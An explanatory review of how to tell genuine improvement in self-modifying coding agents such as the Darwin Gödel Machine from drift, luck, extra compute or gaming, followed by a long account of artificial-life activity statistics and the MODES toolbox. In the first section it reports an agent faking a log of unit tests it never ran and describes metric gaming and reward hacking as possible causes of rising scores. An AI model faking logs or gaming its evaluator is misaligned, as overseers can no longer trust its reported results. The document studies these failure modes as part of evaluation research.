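# Measuring genuine open-ended improvement in self-modifying agent systems

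## Self-modifying agents and why a rising score is ambiguous

A self-modifying agent system is a program, built around a language model, that edits its own prompts, tools or code and keeps some of the edits. The model alone only maps text to text. The harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model, turns it into an agent that can run commands, change files and try again after an error. Since a harness is made of text and code, a model that can program can also rewrite its own harness, and researchers have built many systems that do this. For *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and 74% of them date from 2026.

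Every self-modifying system needs an evaluator, which assigns the score that decides which versions survive. The evaluator can be a test suite, a rubric, a learned judge or a human. In EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, a human did much of the evaluation. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the user read the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. Current systems mostly use an automatic score, which makes long unattended runs possible but means that "better" is whatever the evaluator scores higher. Chen and colleagues include this dependence in their definition of self-improvement. A score may rise because the agent has become more able or for several other reasons, and the score alone doesn't show which.

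### How the loop works

Most of these systems repeatedly choose a stored version of the agent, let it propose an edit to itself, score the edited copy, and then store or discard that copy. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia released in 2025, is a convenient example because its developers published the logs of its runs.

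*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful, so it cannot adopt any change it cannot prove useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes its name from this idea, drops the proof and relies on a coding benchmark.

A run begins with one simple coding agent in an archive, the stored set of versions from which new versions descend. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, describes what happens in each iteration:

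1. The system draws a parent at random from the archive. If s is a version's score and c the number of its children, its weight in the draw is σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks gets a weight of 0.5, and a childless agent that solves 20% gets about 0.05. Once the better agent has nine children, its weight has also dropped to 0.05, so weaker branches still get a turn.
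2. A separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the log of one task that the parent failed, together with the results of tests that the parent never saw. It writes a proposal for a general improvement, and the parent carries out the proposal in its own code.
3. The child attempts ten tasks. If it clears a threshold it attempts another fifty, and on SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents go on to a total of 200. Each agent goes through this evaluation once.
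4. A child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. A child that has broken itself does not. In the main run on SWE-bench, 49% of attempts gave a working agent.

The system deliberately keeps weaker versions. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, some low-scoring ancestors introduced features that led to large gains in their descendants, and a system that always built on the highest-scoring version would have discarded those ancestors.

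The runs lasted 80 iterations. Sakana AI reports that the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues from GitHub, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. These results are from 2025 and used older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench), so they don't show what agents can do now. OpenAI reports that frontier models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Darwin Gödel Machine is still useful because outsiders can check its logs to see what raised its score.

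### What an agent may edit

A score is easier to interpret when the agent can change only a few parts of the system that produces it. The table lists the main parts an agent might change, with an example edit for each and that part's status in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| Part | Example of an edit | In the Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | New instructions for planning a fix | Editable |
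| Tools | An editor that changes a few lines instead of the whole file | Editable |
| Memory | A history of earlier attempts and why they failed | Editable |
| Editing procedure | A new way to diagnose failures | Partly editable: the agent can rewrite the code that carries out edits, but not the step that writes the proposal |
| Selection rule | Different odds for choosing a parent | Fixed |
| Tests or rubric | A looser criterion for a pass | Fixed |
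| Logs | A changed or invented record of a test run | The agent's own activity generates them |
| Model weights | Further training of the model | Fixed |

Logs are used as evidence in later steps, and Sakana AI reports a case in which the agent faked a log of unit tests it had never run.

Related systems differ in which parts the agent can change. The Self-Improving Coding Agent makes its best-scoring version the editor, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine samples parents by their own performance and that of their descendants. Both use a selection rule that their designers wrote. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the whole editing procedure editable but keep the evaluator, task data and model fixed, partly to prevent gaming. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer agent together with the coding agent, but according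 to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the reviewer adds a signal before the full Polyglot evaluation and does not replace it. Systems that rewrite their own definition of success are still rare. Chen and colleagues classify nearly all of their 1,250 papers as improvement against a fixed external evaluator.

### Rival explanations of a rising score

Suppose that the best score in an archive climbs over a run. At least six explanations are available, and several can be true at once:

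- Real capability: the agent builds a better file editor and now fixes bugs in projects it has never met.
- Drift in the agent: edits pile up that repair some tasks and break about as many others, and the score happens to wander upward.
- Drift in the standard: a rubric grows more lenient with each rewrite, so an unchanged essay earns six points in one round and eight in a later one.
- Metric gaming: the agent detects the test script and prints the output that the script accepts.
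- Luck in selection: forty equally good versions take the same test, and the one that had a fortunate run becomes the leader.
- Extra compute: the new version tries every task three times and submits the best attempt, though no single attempt is better than before.

Drift can make the score curve rise even when the agent gains no ability. The usual curve shows the best score so far, which can never fall, so if many versions change at random, the record still goes up.

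A simulation by He suggests that edits with no average benefit could be enough to produce the Darwin Gödel Machine's best score. In the logs of the main SWE-bench run, He found that a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Edits raised the score by 1.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2. He then simulated the run with edits whose true effects average zero, taking the spread of effects, the measurement noise and the share of working children from the real logs. The best score in the simulated runs had a median of 0.51, compared with 0.50 in the real run. He presents this as a check on whether such edits are sufficient to produce the score, and it does not rule out other mechanisms. The simulation also takes its settings from the runs it reproduces, and its 5–95% range is wide (0.37 to 0.65).

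The final agent in the simulation can still be better than the first, because some edits help, others hurt, and selection tends to keep the helpful ones. A rising score therefore doesn't show that the agent makes good edits on average.

Measurement luck appears to have played a smaller part. On He's figures, re-scoring noise adds at most about 3.3 points to a comparison between parent and child, or about 2.3 points to a single score, if noise was similar across runs. If errors are also independent and normally distributed, the luckiest of 40 equally able agents (roughly the number of working children in the run) would score about 5 points above its true level. An error of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two versions, but it is far less than 30 points. There is also some evidence of real capability, because Sakana AI found that an agent evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did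 better with two other models, which a single lucky evaluation would not explain. Luck may matter more in other systems. *SEAR* (2026), a paper on robotics, cites work that attributes a substantial fraction of apparent self-evolution in language-model agents to lucky draws.

The Polyglot results are less reassuring. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose by 24 points, from 14% to 38%, on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark, which consists largely of tasks outside the search. Nearly a third of the gain therefore failed to carry over. Selection luck could explain the shortfall, as could edits that suit those 50 tasks in particular. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) argues more generally that repeatedly adapting to one validation signal encourages overfitting and reward hacking, so later updates may only look like improvements.

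The meaning of a benchmark score can change even if nobody edits the tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described that version of the benchmark, which is the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, as "increasingly contaminated". Contamination means that the data developers use to train new models includes benchmark tasks or their solutions. A score of 50% is therefore weaker evidence of programming ability than it used to be.

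Extra compute can also explain a rising score, but unlike the other explanations, whether it counts against an improvement depends on what one wants to know. For example, one change the Darwin Gödel Machine made to its agent was to generate several solutions and rank them. This helps a user who only wants more issues solved. But to find out whether the agent has become a better programmer, one needs to give the old and new versions the same amount of compute, because the old version might have done as well with three attempts.

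### Three claims that need different evidence

Reports on self-modifying agents tend not to distinguish three claims: that the agent improved, that it keeps improving, and that it is getting better at improving. An agent can improve and then plateau, or keep improving without getting better at improving.

The most modest claim is that the system improved. To support it, the final version should beat the first on tasks that played no part in the search, at matched compute and with enough repeated scoring to average out noise. Claiming that later versions retain the gain requires more evidence. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls for evidence that the successor inherits the change, uses it and still shows the gain when reassessed.

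The claim that a system "keeps improving without a plateau" is about the shape of a curve over time, and comparing two endpoints gives almost no evidence of that shape. Testing the claim takes long runs and tests on which scores can keep rising, since any score capped at 100% must flatten eventually. Eighty iterations are too few to settle the matter. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run even hints at a slowdown, since an analysis by He finds that the mean effect of an edit fell by 2.1 points per ten generations. *StudyBench* (2026) tracked five self-improvement loops on one small model, Qwen3-8B, as they used more computing time. Three of the loops changed the model's weights and two changed only the text around it. One loop stayed at the baseline, two peaked and then declined, and two levelled off. Total computing time ranged from 8 to 614 GPU-hours, and the loop that used the most did not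 reach the highest plateau. These results cover one model and one kind of task, so they do not show that every loop must stall, but they are a reason to require a long run as evidence of continued improvement.

The claim that a system "is getting better at improving" is about the procedure that produces the edits. If G(U, a, B) is the gain that an editing procedure U achieves when it starts from agent a with budget B, the claim is that G(U′, a, B) > G(U, a, B), where U′ is the revised procedure. The starting agent and budget must be the same on both sides, because otherwise U′ may simply have inherited a better agent to work on or had more attempts.

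*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) grades evidence on four levels that capture part of this ambiguity: adaptation within one task (L0), a persistent gain in capability (L1), an inherited revision of the improvement process (L2), and a verified gain in the improver (L3). A rising score tends to obscure the difference between L2 and L3, because a system can rewrite its editing procedure and pass the new version on even if that version is no better than the old one.

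Sakana AI argues that when a Darwin Gödel Machine agent scores higher on coding, it has also become better at improving itself, because editing one's own code is a coding task. This is reasonable, but the logs only partly support it. They show no sign that higher-scoring parents make more valuable edits. Self-editing did produce working children more often, in 49% of attempts against 33% for a control in which the initial agent edited every descendant. These rates don't measure how much the edits help.

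*SelfSearch* (2026) used the same kind of control, in which the initial agent made every edit while the agents it edited continued to change. With the editor fixed, mean success on SWE-bench Verified fell by 1.7 points with a GPT model and by 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. This is the right type of evidence for the third claim, but the effect is small, and in one of the GPT lineages the fixed editor did slightly better.

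## Evolutionary activity: counting which innovations persist

Researchers were testing the claim that a system "keeps improving without a plateau" long before language-model agents existed. The field of artificial life, which tries to build lifelike systems in software, robots and chemistry, aims for open-endedness, the continued production of new and meaningful forms. In the early 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed measuring part of this with evolutionary activity statistics. These use a record of when each part of a system existed instead of a fitness score, on the assumption that a part that stays in use for a long time is probably useful.

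### The statistics and a worked example

*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) gives the version that the later tests build on. The first step is to choose a component, the unit whose presence the statistics track. It can be a gene, a whole genotype, a species or, in a self-modifying agent, a tool. Each component has a counter that goes up by one in every time step in which the component exists. The counters have no effect on the system.

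- Activity increment: Δᵢ(t) = 1 if component i exists at time t, and 0 otherwise.
- Component activity: aᵢ(t) = Δᵢ(0) + Δᵢ(1) + … + Δᵢ(t) while component i exists, and 0 when it is absent.
- Diversity: D(t) = the number of components with aᵢ(t) > 0.
- Total cumulative activity: A_cum(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), over all components.
- Mean cumulative activity: Ā_cum(t) = A_cum(t) / D(t).
- New activity: A_new(t) = (1 / D(t)) × Σ aᵢ(t), over only those components with a₀ ≤ aᵢ(t) ≤ a₁.

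The band from a₀ to a₁ is meant to catch components that have lasted long enough to suggest they are useful but are not yet old. Anything below a₀ may be a random mutation about to vanish, and anything above a₁ is already established.

Suppose a system has three components with activities 10, 5 and 2, and new activity is measured in a band from 2 to 6. Total activity is 17, and mean activity is 17 / 3 = 5.67. Two components fall within the band, so new activity is (5 + 2) / 3 = 2.33. After ten steps in which no components appear or disappear, the activities are 20, 15 and 12. The total is now 47 and the mean is 15.67, but new activity is zero because no component is in the band. A plot of the mean alone would show steady growth over those ten steps, even though no new components had appeared.

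New activity can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose another system, sampled every second step, always holds three components with activities 2, 4 and 6, because a newcomer has replaced the oldest one each time. New activity and mean activity both stay at 4, and total activity stays at 12. The system keeps innovating but doesn't accumulate activity. Rechtsteiner and Bedau (1999), in *A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity*, call total and new activity the extent and the intensity of evolutionary activity, and point out that they are independent. A claim of unbounded evolution needs both new activity that doesn't die out and total activity that keeps growing.

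### The neutral shadow

A component can also last a long time without selection favoring it. In simulations without selection, Rechtsteiner and Bedau found that mean activity was roughly inversely proportional to the mutation rate. Halving the mutation rate would therefore about double mean activity without any adaptation, so raw activity means little without a control.

The control is a neutral shadow, a copy of the evolving system in which random choice replaces selection. Bedau and colleagues built one for Echo, John Holland's model in which agents fight, trade and mate in a world of limited resources. Whenever an agent is born in Echo, a randomly chosen shadow member reproduces, and whenever an agent dies, a randomly chosen shadow member dies. The mutation rate is the same in both populations. Shadow members have no location, eat nothing and never meet each other. A shadow genotype may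 survive for a long time, but only through luck.

Bedau and colleagues also use the shadow to set the threshold a₀. They collect every activity value from a whole run of Echo and its shadow, and plot how common each value is in each system. Low values are more common in the shadow, where being well adapted gives a genotype no advantage, and high values are more common in Echo. The two curves cross at an activity a′, where a value is equally likely to have come from either system. They take a narrow band around this crossing, a′ ± 0.05 × (a_max − a′), where a_max is the highest activity in either system. In one Echo run, the curves crossed at 210,000 and the band ran from 170,000 to 250,000.

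Values in half of that band are more common in the shadow than in Echo, so a component's arrival in the band is weak evidence that it is adaptive. A second step does more to screen out non-adaptive activity. Bedau and colleagues subtract the shadow's new and mean activity from Echo's, and if the remainder is negligible or negative, they count the adaptive activity as zero.

Each new system needs its own shadow, which is laborious to build, and results from different shadows are hard to compare. Rechtsteiner and Bedau tried a generic substitute, a population of abstract genotypes with an adjustable size, reproduction rate and mutation rate. It behaved much like the custom-built shadows on two simple models of foraging agents. But they had to treat population size and reproduction rate as constants, and both vary in many artificial systems.

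### Classes of dynamics

Bedau and colleagues classify systems by the long-run behaviour of diversity, new activity and mean activity, after correction with the shadow. They began with three classes: no adaptive activity, bounded activity and unbounded activity. Standish records in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* that Bedau added another class when presenting the work. Channon later split the unbounded class according to which quantity grows. Papers number the classes differently; the table uses the original numbers with Channon's letters.

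| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: none | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Components last no longer than under random choice |
| Bedau's addition: unbounded but uncreative | Bounded | Zero | Unbounded | Old components persist and nothing new becomes established |
| 2: bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | New adaptations replace old ones |
| 3a: unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The number of adaptive components keeps growing |
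| 3b: unbounded | Bounded | Positive | Unbounded | The number of components levels off, but they accumulate ever more activity |
| 3c: unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Unbounded | Both quantities grow |

If the worked example continued indefinitely, it would belong in the uncreative class. Standish found the same pattern in Ecolab, a mathematical model of an evolving ecology, when the mutation rate was very low. The model lost its unviable species, settled into a stable community and kept accumulating activity. Channon instead puts such cases in class 1 because they contain no significant new components, but neither scheme counts them as open-ended.

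"Unbounded" has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary mathematics. Bedau and colleagues call a quantity f unbounded if the limit of sup f(t) / t is above zero as t goes to infinity, where sup f(t) is the highest value so far. This means the highest value must grow at least in proportion to time. Diversity that grew with the square root of time would eventually pass any ceiling but still count as bounded. A quantity is "positive" if its long-run average is above zero.

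### Echo and the fossil record

Bedau and colleagues ran Echo with many combinations of three settings: the mutation rate, the probability that agents interact, and a metabolic tax that drains their resources. With almost no mutation, Echo contained a single genotype most of the time. With mutation at nearly every position, almost every child had a new genotype, and good genotypes did not persist. In both cases Echo behaved like its shadow, which puts it in class 1. At moderate mutation rates, with frequent interaction and a fairly high tax, new and mean activity were well above the shadow's. But diversity levelled off in every run, so Echo never got beyond class 2.

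For comparison, Bedau and colleagues used two fossil data sets, one with 7,111 families from all kingdoms and one with 3,358 families of marine animals. The components are taxonomic families, and a family's activity is the time since it first appeared. Over the Phanerozoic, the period that starts with the Cambrian explosion, diversity grew, new activity stayed positive and mean activity did not keep rising. This pattern is class 3a. Bedau and colleagues knew of no artificial system that behaved like the biosphere in this way, and building one became the field's target.

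Life on Earth may well be open-ended, but the evidence that put it in class 3 had to meet a lower standard than an artificial system does, because the fossil data have no shadow. Bedau and colleagues argue that they need none, because a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving a fossil. They also acknowledge a sampling bias called the "pull of the present". More fossils are available from recent periods, which by itself makes diversity appear to grow. Standish adds a geographical explanation for the growth. If diversity rises with land area to the power 0.3 and a single continent breaks into six equal and isolated ones, total diversity should grow by a factor of 6^0.7, or about 3.5. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but says it would account for a significant part of the growth since the Permian.

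### Geb and the repaired test

*Passing the ALife test* (Channon, 2001) reported the first artificial system to reach class 3 without ongoing human input. The system, Geb, is a 20-by-20 grid with at most 400 agents. Each agent has a neural network that grows during its life according to rules in its genome, and the agents can mate, kill, turn and move. No fitness function ranks them, and each agent's reproductive success depends on its interactions with the others.

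Channon treated the developmental rules that an agent actually uses as components, counting only the parts of each rule where a mutation is likely to matter. In a typical run, with more than 580 million births over six million time steps, total and mean activity rose far faster than in the shadow, and new activity remained positive. The small population and the limit on network size guaranteed that diversity would be bounded, so the result was class 3b. Seventeen of the twenty runs looked like this. In two of the others, the population nearly died out, and in the third, a spreading mutation stopped the only surviving species from reproducing.

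Channon then argued against relying on this success. The shadow begins with the same population as the real run but then evolves separately. Millions of steps later, its genomes may be quite unlike the real ones, and the fate of a random mutation in the shadow no longer shows what random selection would do in Geb. The choice of band had already suggested a problem. The two activity curves crossed at about 142,000, but such values were common in the shadow by the end of the run, so Channon set the band by hand at 280,000 to 320,000.

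Channon also objected to using the mean because, when diversity is bounded, a single component that never disappears is enough to make it grow without limit. The median follows the typical component instead. If one component has an activity of 1,000 and four others have 5 each, the mean is 204 and the median is 5. Geb had passed the test on mean activity, but in the 2001 analysis its median activity seemed to be bounded after the shadow's was subtracted, so it apparently failed on that measure. Channon did not trust the shadow for either measure and called the result inconclusive.

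Channon (2003), in *Improving and still passing the ALife test*, introduced a repair. Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, the full account from 2006, sets it out in three steps:

1. At regular intervals, every thousand time steps in Geb, the program records which components exist. It then overwrites the shadow with the current real population and its activity history. The shadow runs under random selection only until the next record, so it has little time to diverge.
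2. At each record, the program compares the two systems component by component: Δᵢᴺ(t) = Δᵢᴿ(t) − Δᵢˢ(t), where R stands for the real run, S for the shadow and N for the normalised value. A component gains a point if it survived in the real run and not in the shadow, loses a point in the reverse case, and otherwise stays where it was.
3. The program adds up these points to give each component's normalised activity. The total, mean and median cover only the components present in the real run.

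If a component survives ten intervals in the real run and the shadow loses it in four of them, its raw count is 10 and its normalised activity is 4. If the shadow never loses it, its normalised activity is zero, however old it is. Normalised activity therefore comes much closer than the raw count to measuring how much of a component's persistence random selection would not have produced.

The threshold for new activity also had to change. If a component does not affect survival, the real run and the shadow are interchangeable for it, so its normalised activity is as likely to fall as to rise. The most negative value in a run therefore indicates how far chance can raise the activity of a useless component. In Geb no value fell as low as −30, so Channon set the threshold at +30. Each component is counted as new only once, when it reaches the threshold.

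With these changes Geb passed again, and this time the median grew as well as the total and mean. Five of the twenty new runs were exceptions, either because of near-extinction or because the only species stopped reproducing. Channon also considers whether Geb's lengthening genomes could produce the growth automatically. Longer genomes alone are not enough, because if selection in the real run were random too, each component's normalised activity would be a random walk around zero.

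A test that one system passes might also be too easy. In *Validation of evolutionary activity metrics for long-term evolutionary dynamics*, Stout and Spector (2005) tried to "break" the test by getting clearly non-lifelike systems into class 3. According to Channon's account, they tried populations that change only by genetic drift, populations with a fixed fitness function, and populations whose fitness function switches at regular intervals. None reached class 3. They suggested that simple fitness functions force a trade-off between innovation and persistence. A constantly changing target keeps rewarding new components but makes old ones useless. Passing requires a target that changes while past innovations keep their value. Stout and Spector credited the component-level normalisation with much of the test's robustness. Their experiments are good evidence against the most obvious false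 positives, but a handful of failed attempts can't rule out that some trivial system would pass.

### The Tree of Life Simulation

*A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) turns the test into a sequence of steps. Tokyo type 1 is the ongoing generation of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. The first step, which takes little work, is to compute the raw total activity without a shadow and stop if it is bounded. Only systems with unbounded total activity need the shadow and the full classification. Channon lists three such systems that are self-contained: the biosphere, Geb and a computational ecosystem by Pichler. Geb was the only artificial one that had also passed with normalised statistics.

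A March 2026 test shows how much the shadow can change the result. *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) examined the Tree of Life Simulation, in which agents move about a grid, eat each other and clone themselves. Offspring inherit properties such as speed, energy capacity and maximum lifespan, sometimes with mutations. A component was one value of one property, such as a speed of 3. In twenty runs of two million steps each, raw total activity appeared unbounded in eight, bounded in four and unclear in eight. But new activity was zero most of the time in all twenty, and the normalised total and median were bounded and even falling.

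The eight apparently unbounded runs are weak evidence of open-endedness, because raw total activity grows whenever old components survive. The choice of component may also have made the growth look unbounded. If a speed of 3 disappears from the population and later returns, the formula resumes its old count, so recurring values could raise the total without any innovation.

In the run that de Pinho and Sinapayen present as typical, the normalised values fell below zero. A component loses points when it persists in the shadow but not in the real run, so gene values seem to have persisted less under natural selection than under random selection. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that random selection allows more diversity. They conclude that the simulation is probably not open-ended, but say that different settings, or an analysis of individuals or species, might give a different answer.

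### What to count as a component

Every use of these statistics depends on which components are counted. Bedau and colleagues accept that one system can belong to different classes at different levels, for instance when its genes keep changing but its bodies do not. In his work on Geb, Channon first counted whole developmental rules as components, but many mutations changed a rule without changing the agent, and each one ended the old rule's count and started a new one at zero. Excluding the parts of the rule where such mutations were common reduced the problem, though he expected it to grow again as the rules lengthened.

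Activity statistics also face what Bedau and colleagues call the "emergence" problem. Researchers must list the kinds of component before counting, so the statistics don't directly register an entirely new kind. The fossil record avoids this problem because palaeontologists define the families afterwards. For other systems, Bedau and colleagues reply that a major innovation should be visible at more than one level. For example, someone who tracked only cell types would still see a burst of new activity when multicellular life appeared. This reply is plausible where a new level of organisation changes the parts below it, but it helps less if the new structure is a new arrangement of old parts.

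### Whether persistence is the right sign

Subtracting the shadow removes components that last by chance, but not those preserved by stabilising selection, where every departure from a working design dies out. These components are useful, and they keep accumulating normalised activity for as long as random selection would lose them. The safeguards are the requirement of positive new activity and the use of the median, but the median only makes the test harder to pass. In a system with 50 components, 26 permanent ones are enough to make the median grow, and turnover among the other 24 can supply the new activity. Channon observes that many of Geb's components keep accumulating activity and does not find this suspicious, since humans share many old genes with mice, flies and even plants. Class 3b is therefore compatible with a large preserved core and a changing fringe, which is a more modest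 achievement than the word "unbounded" suggests.

The opposite error is to miss adaptation that is too fast to persist. *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (Maley, 1999) illustrates this with Urmodel 4, one of four toy models in which 32-bit genotypes spread across a grid. Hosts evolve to mismatch their parasites' bit patterns while the parasites evolve to match them. A mutation that helps a parasite spreads quickly, but the hosts then evolve a response that makes it useless. Selection is strong throughout, yet mean activity is lower than in the shadow.

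Maley proposes counting growth instead of age. If pᵢ(t) is the number of copies of component i, new adaptive activity becomes the number of components with pᵢ(t) > p₀ and aᵢ(t) < k₀, meaning those that have become common while still young. A shadow would set both thresholds. This measure could distinguish a stagnant system from one with rapid adaptive turnover, which the standard statistics do not do for the Tree of Life Simulation. But it does not measure whether gains accumulate, so it could replace only the new-activity half of the test. The MODES toolbox instead replaces the shadow with a filter for lineages that persist, and Channon objects that this cannot distinguish adaptive persistence from any other kind.

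### Inferring "unbounded" from a finite run

Maley also claimed that Urmodels 3 and 4 had reached unbounded evolutionary activity, which would cast doubt on the test because both models are very simple. In Urmodel 3, parasites adapt to a fixed landscape of hosts, and the run stops when half the grid is full. Diversity and mean activity rose throughout. New activity was below the shadow's but rising, while the shadow's was falling, and Maley expected the curves to cross if the system kept growing.

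Channon rejects both claims. Urmodel 3 had less new activity than its shadow, and he saw no reason to expect it to overtake the shadow. Urmodel 4 had lower mean activity than its shadow, and Maley examined both models only while they were still filling up. Channon has the better case on Urmodel 3, because its observed new activity is zero under the subtraction rule and it passes only by extrapolation. His objection to Urmodel 4 is less decisive, since it assumes that adaptive components outlast random ones, which Maley disputes. Maley himself wrote that "no one would be satisfied" with Urmodel 3 as an open-ended system, and he was hardly defending either model as lifelike.

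There was a serious argument for stopping early. Every system has a ceiling, even if it is only the number of molecules on the planet, and most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth goes unused. Maley infers that life is still in its growth phase, so a fair comparison would look at artificial systems in their growth phase too. If that is right, the fossil record also shows growth that has not yet reached its limit, rather than unbounded growth.

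The formal definition takes time to infinity, so every verdict from a real run is an extrapolation. The judgement is often informal. De Pinho and Sinapayen, for example, classified their curves by eye and list this as a limitation. Channon's procedure replaces literal unboundedness of diversity with "indefinite scalability", an idea from David Ackley. When a quantity hits a ceiling, researchers raise the physical limit responsible, such as memory or population size, and check whether the ceiling rises too. They can then make a claim such as "diversity kept increasing up to this population size", which others can check and extend. This tests for ceilings that the hardware imposes, but it can't rule out that growth would have stopped in a longer run, so Channon also wants claims to state how long the growth lasted.

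In the same analysis of Geb, the complexity of the most complex agents, measured as the number of different developmental components in use, rose only logarithmically with the limits on population and network size. Channon estimates that a population of 6.4 quadrillion agents would reach about 53 active "genes" per agent, whereas the roundworm *C. elegans* has roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes. It is also unclear what Geb's later agents can do. Channon could describe the early strategies, such as agents that turn in circles while trying to fight and mate, and "rebels" that learn to face them and attack. After that the networks became too complicated to interpret, and the evidence that evolution continued comes almost entirely from the activity counts.

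## Measuring change, novelty, complexity and ecology separately

Evolutionary activity statistics sort a whole system into a class. *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2018) instead proposes measuring four things separately: how much a population changes, how much of that change is new, how complex its members become, and how diverse the population is. MODES stands for Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems.

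Dolson and colleagues object to pass-or-fail classes mainly because they give researchers too little information. The field broadly agrees that no artificial system is close to being fully open-ended, so most systems fail, and a failure doesn't show whether the latest redesign helped. Dolson and colleagues also think a system can reach the top class without being what anyone would call open-ended. They cite Maley's toy models, although Channon denies that those models pass. They treat open-endedness as a continuum and want researchers to be able to alter one setting and see which quantity changes.

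The four quantities depend on one another. A population that has stopped changing can't produce anything new, and without new forms neither complexity nor diversity can grow indefinitely, so measuring all four helps locate where a system gets stuck. Dolson and colleagues name a fifth hallmark, major transitions, in which separate individuals combine into a larger one, as single cells did when multicellular life evolved. The toolbox can't measure these transitions yet.

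### The persistence filter

Most mutants in an evolving population soon die out, and counting them would inflate every measure. MODES can use a neutral shadow to deal with this, but Dolson and colleagues used a persistence filter, which is easier to build because it needs only a record of ancestry:

1. At time A, the program gives every organism its own label.
2. Offspring inherit the label for the next t generations.
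3. At time A + t, the program checks which labels still exist. It measures the genomes from time A that have living descendants and ignores the rest.

The right value of t depends on what the filter should remove. Harmful mutants disappear within a few generations, so a small t is enough to remove them. Neutral mutants can last much longer. In a well-mixed asexual population of N individuals without selection, the median time until everyone alive descends from one member of the original population is 2N generations, or 400 generations for 200 individuals. Selection shortens this time considerably, which is why Dolson and colleagues consider lower values of t workable. If t is longer than this time and several lineages still pass the filter, something such as separate niches is probably keeping them all alive.

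An agent archive would need a modified filter. The Darwin Gödel Machine never deletes a working version, so every lineage in its archive would pass the filter at any value of t. One could instead count a version as persistent only if its descendants were still producing children t iterations later.

### Finding the meaningful sites

Two persistent genomes may differ only in parts that don't affect fitness, so MODES reduces each genome to its meaningful sites, the positions that do. To find them, it removes each site in turn, or replaces it with a null instruction, and measures fitness again. In Avida, a platform for evolving self-copying programs, only replacement works, because removing an instruction changes the spacing between others, and that spacing can carry information.

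Suppose a genome consists of six instructions, ABCDEF, and has a fitness of 10. Replacing A lowers fitness to 7, replacing C to 4, and replacing E to 9. Replacing B, D or F alone leaves fitness unchanged. The genome therefore has three meaningful sites and reduces to A, C and E.

But B and D might be backups for each other, so that fitness falls only when both are missing. Testing them as a pair would bring the count to five. Testing only single replacements can thus make a fragile genome look more complex than a robust one that does the same job. Dolson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing several sites at once, but the number of tests rises quickly. A genome of 100 sites has 100 single replacements and 4,950 pairs.

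### Computing the four measures

Let Pₖ be the set of reduced genomes that pass the filter at sample k.

- Change: the number of genomes in Pₖ that were not in Pₖ₋₁.
- Novelty: the number of genomes in Pₖ that were not in any earlier set.
- Complexity: the largest number of meaningful sites in any genome in Pₖ.
- Ecology: the Shannon entropy −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of persistent organisms that have reduced genome i. It is high when many types are about equally common.

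As an example, take five organisms at generation 100 and a filter length of 50 generations:

| Organism | Meaningful sites | Living descendants at generation 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, E | Yes |
| 2 | A, C, E | Yes |
| 3 | A, C | Yes |
| 4 | A, C, E, G | No |
| 5 | C, G | No |

Organisms 1 to 3 pass, and they contain two distinct reduced genomes, ACE and AC. Suppose that only CE passed at the previous sample, and that AC passed at an earlier one. Change is 2, because neither genome was in the previous set, but novelty is 1, because AC had passed before. Complexity is 3. Organism 4 has four meaningful sites, but it doesn't count because its line died out. Two thirds of the persistent organisms are ACE and one third are AC, which gives an ecology score of 0.92 bits.

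The change measure also helps with the problem that stabilising selection causes for activity statistics, because a large preserved core adds nothing to change.

### Tests on NK landscapes and Avida

Dolson and colleagues tested the measures on two systems whose behaviour they already understood well. In an NK landscape, a genome is a string of N zeros and ones, and each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own value and those of the next K sites. A higher K makes the landscape more rugged. The baseline had N = 20, K = 3, a population of 200 and a mutation rate of 0.05 per site, and the filter length always equalled the population size.

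Eight treatments each changed the baseline. Six set a parameter to a new value: K = 10, N = 100, a mutation rate of 0.005 or 0.1, or a population of 20 or 1,000. Another switched the fitness function every 500 generations, and the last used fitness sharing, in which similar organisms reduce each other's fitness.

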